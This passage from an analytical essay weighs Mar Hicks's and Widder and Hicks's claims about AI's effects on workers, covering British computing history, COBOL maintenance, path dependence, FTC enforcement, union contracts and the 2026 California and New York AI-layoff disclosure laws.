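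Widder and Hicks also wrote of AI's "disciplining" effects on workers, for which there is more direct testimony. Jacobin quotes Wendy Taylor, an Amazon packer, on her employer: "They know every move you make". Workers there have alleged that Amazon used algorithmic management to stifle union organizing. Most of this surveillance does not need generative AI, but it fits Hicks's older point that employers buy machines partly for control. Merchant argues that AI is so far mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing them by the tens of millions. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant 2026), he draws on interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. The interviews are good evidence of how employers can use AI, but not of how often they do, because he sought out people it had affected.

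### Women's jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that women are more exposed to AI than men on average, and they recommend watching for differences between the sexes. Bank tellers, office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists all rank fairly high on their measure. Most workers in these jobs are women, and some of the jobs descend from the kind of office work that the British government once put in its Excluded Grades.

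We can't tell from exposure alone whether women will lose more, because an exposed worker might lose her job, do it faster, or move up. In the British case, the damage came from managers' decisions about who could have the better posts. A fair test of Hicks's argument would therefore track who gets the new jobs overseeing AI, what those jobs pay, and whether the clerks whose tasks AI takes over can apply for them.

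### When the threat is real

Widder and Hicks first posted their essay in August 2024, and its account of the technology is now out of date. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and The Baffler notes that AI can already automate many everyday workflows in software engineering, finance and customer service. In a diagnostic trial that Sánchez reviews, even GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on written cases by itself, while physicians scored 74% without it and 76% with it.

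The essay's bubble forecast has done no better so far. Widder and Hicks described the hype bubble as already deflating, and cited Sequoia Capital's and Goldman Sachs's doubts about AI spending. Two years later, Jacobin puts Nvidia's market value at more than $100 million per employee and the valuations of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $140 million to $167 million per employee. These figures show that any bubble hadn't deflated, but they don't rule one out, because prices are also high before a bubble bursts. Hicks was more cautious when speaking to the UVA School of Data Science, saying only that many people thought the bubble might be bursting.

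Jobs won't necessarily vanish as fast as AI companies predict. In mid-2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, AI is well established in medical imaging, and there is a shortage of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their job. They also check patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign reports. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

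The economist Adam Ozimek complains in EIG's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026) that the same pessimists sometimes fear both that AI is useless and that it will replace everyone. Widder and Hicks have a partial defense, since even a useless machine can hold down wages while people believe in it. But employers who try such a machine should eventually stop believing in it, so the threat of replacement probably can't hold down pay forever.

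Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote *Why We Fear AI*, attack the focus on hype from the left in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. Their examples of hype critics are Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, but the argument applies to Hicks too. Calling a product hype is a technical claim that it can't do what its sellers promise. Blix and Glimmer accept that many such promises are false, but they think this matters mainly to investors, because workers can lose out to a machine that does worse work than they do. Companies often accept lower quality for a much lower price, as buyers of fast fashion and IKEA furniture do, so even a worse machine can make workers replaceable, which drives their wages down.

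Blix and Glimmer agree with Widder and Hicks that the threat itself hurts workers. Widder and Hicks treat AI's "poor facsimiles" as a reason to think the threat may be empty, while Blix and Glimmer argue that a poor copy makes the threat real if it is cheap enough. Their argument is stronger, because employers consider price as well as quality. But their prediction of falling wages has the same problem with the pay data. It treats AI as a substitute for the worker, when AI that does part of a job can also make the rest more valuable.

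The best argument against replacing workers with AI depends on whether AI can do the work. If it can't, critics can appeal to employers' self-interest by urging them to test the product, keep their experienced staff, and remember what happened to British computing. If it can, an employer may lose nothing by replacing people, and telling workers that AI is all hype leaves them unprepared. Miessler makes this complaint about Doctorow in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*. He thinks most jobs are going away permanently, which the employment data so far do not support, but he is right that the advice would have to change if AI can do the work. The dispute would then be mainly about who gets the savings and who bears the losses.

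Several of Hicks's claims would hold even if the threat to jobs is real. Employers could still use AI to control workers, undervalue work because of who does it, and hide the people a system depends on. Pressure on wages would, if anything, be greater. But the claim that models often fail to automate work would not hold, and the British warning would be much weaker, because the Civil Service suffered from a shortage of people for work that only people could do.

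The prediction of brittle infrastructure is harder to judge. If AI can maintain the systems it helps to build, losing human experts will do less harm than it did in Britain. But AI might handle nearly all the maintenance and fail at the rest. Employers would then need experienced people to step in, and they might have too few, because firms are not now filling the jobs where some of those people would have started their careers.

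## What the history implies for governing AI at work

An employer that stops training beginners today may not find out for ten years whether that was a mistake. Hicks's work on how technologies become permanent suggests that by then the decision could be very hard to reverse.

### How early adoption becomes permanent

Widder and Hicks trace a pattern through railroads, cars, electricity and computers. Sellers present a technology as inevitable. Customers then build it into their infrastructure and routines, often before it works well, and the sellers count on this to "save a spot" for a fuller version later. The more a customer has rearranged, the harder it is to go back, so even a poor product has a good chance of staying. Historians use the term path dependence for the way early choices about a technology make later alternatives harder to adopt.

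Their main example is IBM, which re-engineered its customers' offices so that the workflow fitted its computers. A customer who later wanted a different machine would presumably have had to change the office again. Widder and Hicks think AI companies want something similar when they urge businesses to adapt to AI in advance. They also warn that firms that move more of their systems to the cloud to use AI will depend on cloud companies even if the AI disappoints.

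Users can still change a design before it settles. Widder and Hicks say there is also a chance to reject it, "small and sometimes unlikely — but not impossible". In their example, artists objected to Adobe's vague terms about training AI on customers' work, and the company clarified that it would do so only in specific circumstances. This was a modest change, since Adobe kept building generative AI.

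A technology can be path dependent and still be worth having. Railroads and power grids also needed huge early commitments, and few people would now want to remove them. The argument supports caution about commitments that are hard to undo, and commitments to AI vary widely in this respect. Briefly's excerpt from the introduction to Hicks's 2025 interview mentions colleges creating AI certificates, often with AI companies' backing. A college can drop a certificate fairly easily, but a firm that has gone years without hiring junior staff can't quickly make up for it.

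Widder and Hicks don't say how long the early period lasts or how anyone would know it had ended. In 2024 Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science that "we're still in a position where we should think about this development". By March 2026, Paris was complaining in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* that users found it hard to turn AI off in email and search engines.

### Existing law

Regulators can act in that early period without waiting for new legislation if existing laws apply. Widder and Hicks cite Lina Khan, who said in 2023, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In September 2024 the FTC used its ordinary powers over deceptive advertising in a case against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer". The case is close to Hicks's concern about machines that can't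 do the jobs their sellers promise.

The approach has survived only in part. Khan left the FTC in early 2025, and that December the agency set aside an order against Rytr, another AI company from the same group of cases. Some senators now want the FTC to enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Private lawsuits don't depend on who runs the agency. An employment lawyer quoted by Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, says courts are letting claims against software vendors go forward, as in a case against the human resources company Workday, without excusing the employers who use the software.

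Laws against deception and discrimination still leave a large gap, because an employer who openly replaces people with a cheaper and somewhat worse machine has probably broken neither kind of law.

### Bargaining

Union contracts can cover some of what those laws leave out, but Widder and Hicks call the AI protections won by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, "meager". They say the issue distracted from other crucial contract negotiations, though it may have raised the profile of the union's 2023 strike. They don't estimate how much bargaining time it took. If they are right, AI harmed actors by drawing attention away from their other demands before it had replaced many of them.

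A later contract, covering SAG-AFTRA's video game performers, went further. The performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and approved the agreement a year later. It requires employers to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them and to disclose how the replicas are used. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so a company can't use their replicas to keep production going. These terms put real limits on employers' control, but performers had to strike for almost a year to win them.

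Contracts protect only the people they cover, and many illustrators work freelance, so unions have also turned to legislation. The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers support the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), which would tax the technology industry to help pay for training and a stronger safety net.

### Keeping people who can maintain the system

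In April 2020, as pandemic layoffs overwhelmed New Jersey's unemployment insurance system, Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* quotes him blaming "legacy systems". Other states had similar trouble, and COBOL became a national joke.

In *Built to Last*, Hicks found that the failure was in the newer website where people filed their claims, not in the older COBOL system behind it. Bill Hinshaw, who runs a company of veteran COBOL programmers and was in contact with the state, likewise told Communications of the ACM that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it. Hinshaw sells COBOL expertise, so he isn't a neutral witness. But a journalist who had helped spread the original story also had second thoughts about it, and wrote in Governing that the state's spokespeople later suggested they had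 enough programmers after all.

Hicks thinks COBOL was an easy scapegoat because it had low prestige. C, another programming language, dates from 1972 but isn't mocked for its age. People looked down on COBOL partly because it was easy to learn. One woman Hicks interviewed, Juliet Muro Oeffinger, had taught it at an Indiana utility to a room full of men who had never worked with computers.

Larson (2026), in *Don't Inhale*, takes the opposite view and calls COBOL "the asbestos of programming languages". He writes that few of New Jersey's employees knew how to update the system, and cites a rough calculation that COBOL's inefficiencies cost the American economy $105 billion in 2020. Larson and Hicks could both be partly right, because a system can process every claim it receives and still be slow to update when benefit rules change. Hicks identified what crashed, but that doesn't prove that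 keeping the old code was cheap.

The New Jersey case is also weaker evidence about lost staff than Hinshaw's company, because a shortage of programmers can't explain the failure if the state had enough of them. Hinshaw built his company as other firms were letting their COBOL programmers go, and staffed it mostly with older freelancers who aren't guaranteed work. Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020) describes his phone "ringing off the hook". Employers had stopped paying for this skill year-round and then needed it urgently.

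The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, shows why managers make that mistake. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Very little broke, and many people concluded that the danger had been hype. Zachary Loeb, a historian at Purdue, disputed this at Hicks's 2024 conference on AI's inevitability. According to Hicks's summary for the UVA School of Data Science, Loeb argued that little broke because "legions of programmers" had spent the late 1990s fixing things. Maintenance is easy to cut because people don't see the failures it prevents. But the same reasoning could justify almost any maintenance budget. Testing it would require comparing organizations that prepared thoroughly with similar ones that didn't.

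The lesson for AI would be to keep people who can notice when a system is wrong and repair it. But employers have recently cut back on hiring beginners, so a rule that protected only current staff would do little. Addressing Hicks's concern also requires training places.

### What layoff laws count

Britain's equal pay rule of 1955 compared job titles, so it didn't cover the women in the Excluded Grades. Hicks doesn't apply this to AI laws, but it suggests checking whom they leave out. A law that counts only layoffs, or only formal employees, could miss people whose employers demote them, cut their hours, move them onto contracts or never hire them.

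California's SB 951, signed on September 30, 2026, requires employers who announce a mass layoff from July 2027 onward to say whether AI or other automation was a substantial cause, how many jobs it replaced and what those workers did. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) defines a mass layoff as one affecting 50 or more employees within 30 days, at a site with at least 75. Seasonal workers don't count, and neither do film and broadcasting crews whose project has ended.

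The bill's drafters had seen the gap, and the June version, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), covered independent contractors and required employers to report when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation permanently. The committee then proposed moving the layoff rules into California's existing layoff law, and the version that passed counts only employees. It leaves hiring freezes to a single state report, due by 2028, which may recommend a reporting rule. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill, but that alone doesn't prove they caused these changes.

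New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. Publicly traded companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, would have to report every year on AI's effects on their workers, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In early September lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill.

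| Measure | Job losses | Reduced hours | Jobs left unfilled | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 951, June 2026 draft | 50 or more workers in 30 days | No | Yes | Yes, after six months' work |
| SB 951, as enacted | 50 or more employees in 30 days | No | One state report | No |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not among the listed data |

The inference holds up fairly well. None of these measures would have recorded the demotion of the British programmer who trained her own replacements. She kept a job, probably with similar hours, and her replacements were people, not machines. To find cases like hers, a regulator would need to know who held each job before and after a new system arrived, and at what grade and pay.

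A second weakness of these laws is that they rely on employers to say why they cut jobs. New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and Giella reports that no employer cited AI in the following year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. Either count could be badly wrong, because employers may be more willing to mention AI to investors than to the state. In a survey cited by the California committee, 59% of hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

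Another approach is to help people who lose work without requiring proof that AI was responsible. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes a Senate bill that would extend unemployment insurance to more kinds of workers and lengthen benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. The bill could help some people whom a layoff count misses, but it would not help someone who stays employed in a worse job.

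### The case for going ahead

Slowing adoption also has downsides, and not only for employers. If an AI system diagnoses patients more accurately than a doctor alone, a hospital that rejects it to protect its staff may harm patients. Beginners who do better work with a chatbot would also lose that help. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, argues from history that technology makes lives better, and average living standards have indeed risen greatly over the long run.

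The usual reply is that averages don't show who was left worse off. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* points out that the original Luddites, who smashed weaving machines, were skilled workers. They objected to machines that let a few business owners take the profits and control workers' livelihoods. Srinivasa Desikan's *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (2026) finds that the software engineers who benefit from AI tools tend to be senior and to work in the Global North. So average productivity could rise while junior programmers outside the Global North did worse.

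This reply is correct, but it is a better argument for sharing the gains than for refusing the technology. If AI makes a firm much richer, a tax like the one in Kelly's bill could compensate the losers and still leave a surplus. Refusal makes more sense where the gains are doubtful or where nobody could repair the damage later. Paris defends refusal more broadly, calling "simply saying no" a viable option, but a worker who says no alone may lose the job.

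Path dependence suggests a compromise between refusing AI and adopting it everywhere at once. Employers could use AI in ways they can undo, for example by keeping some staff who do the work without it and avoiding contracts that make it hard to leave a supplier. This would cost money, which would be wasted wherever the AI turned out to be reliable. The expense would be justified mainly where a failure would be serious and replacement workers would take years to train.

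Hicks wants people to question claims of inevitability, regulators to use the laws they have, and institutions to pay for maintenance workers as well as products, but doesn't set out a detailed policy. Widder and Hicks propose no statute and don't say who should have the power to refuse a system. That omission is important because managers usually choose the tools and their employees have to use them.
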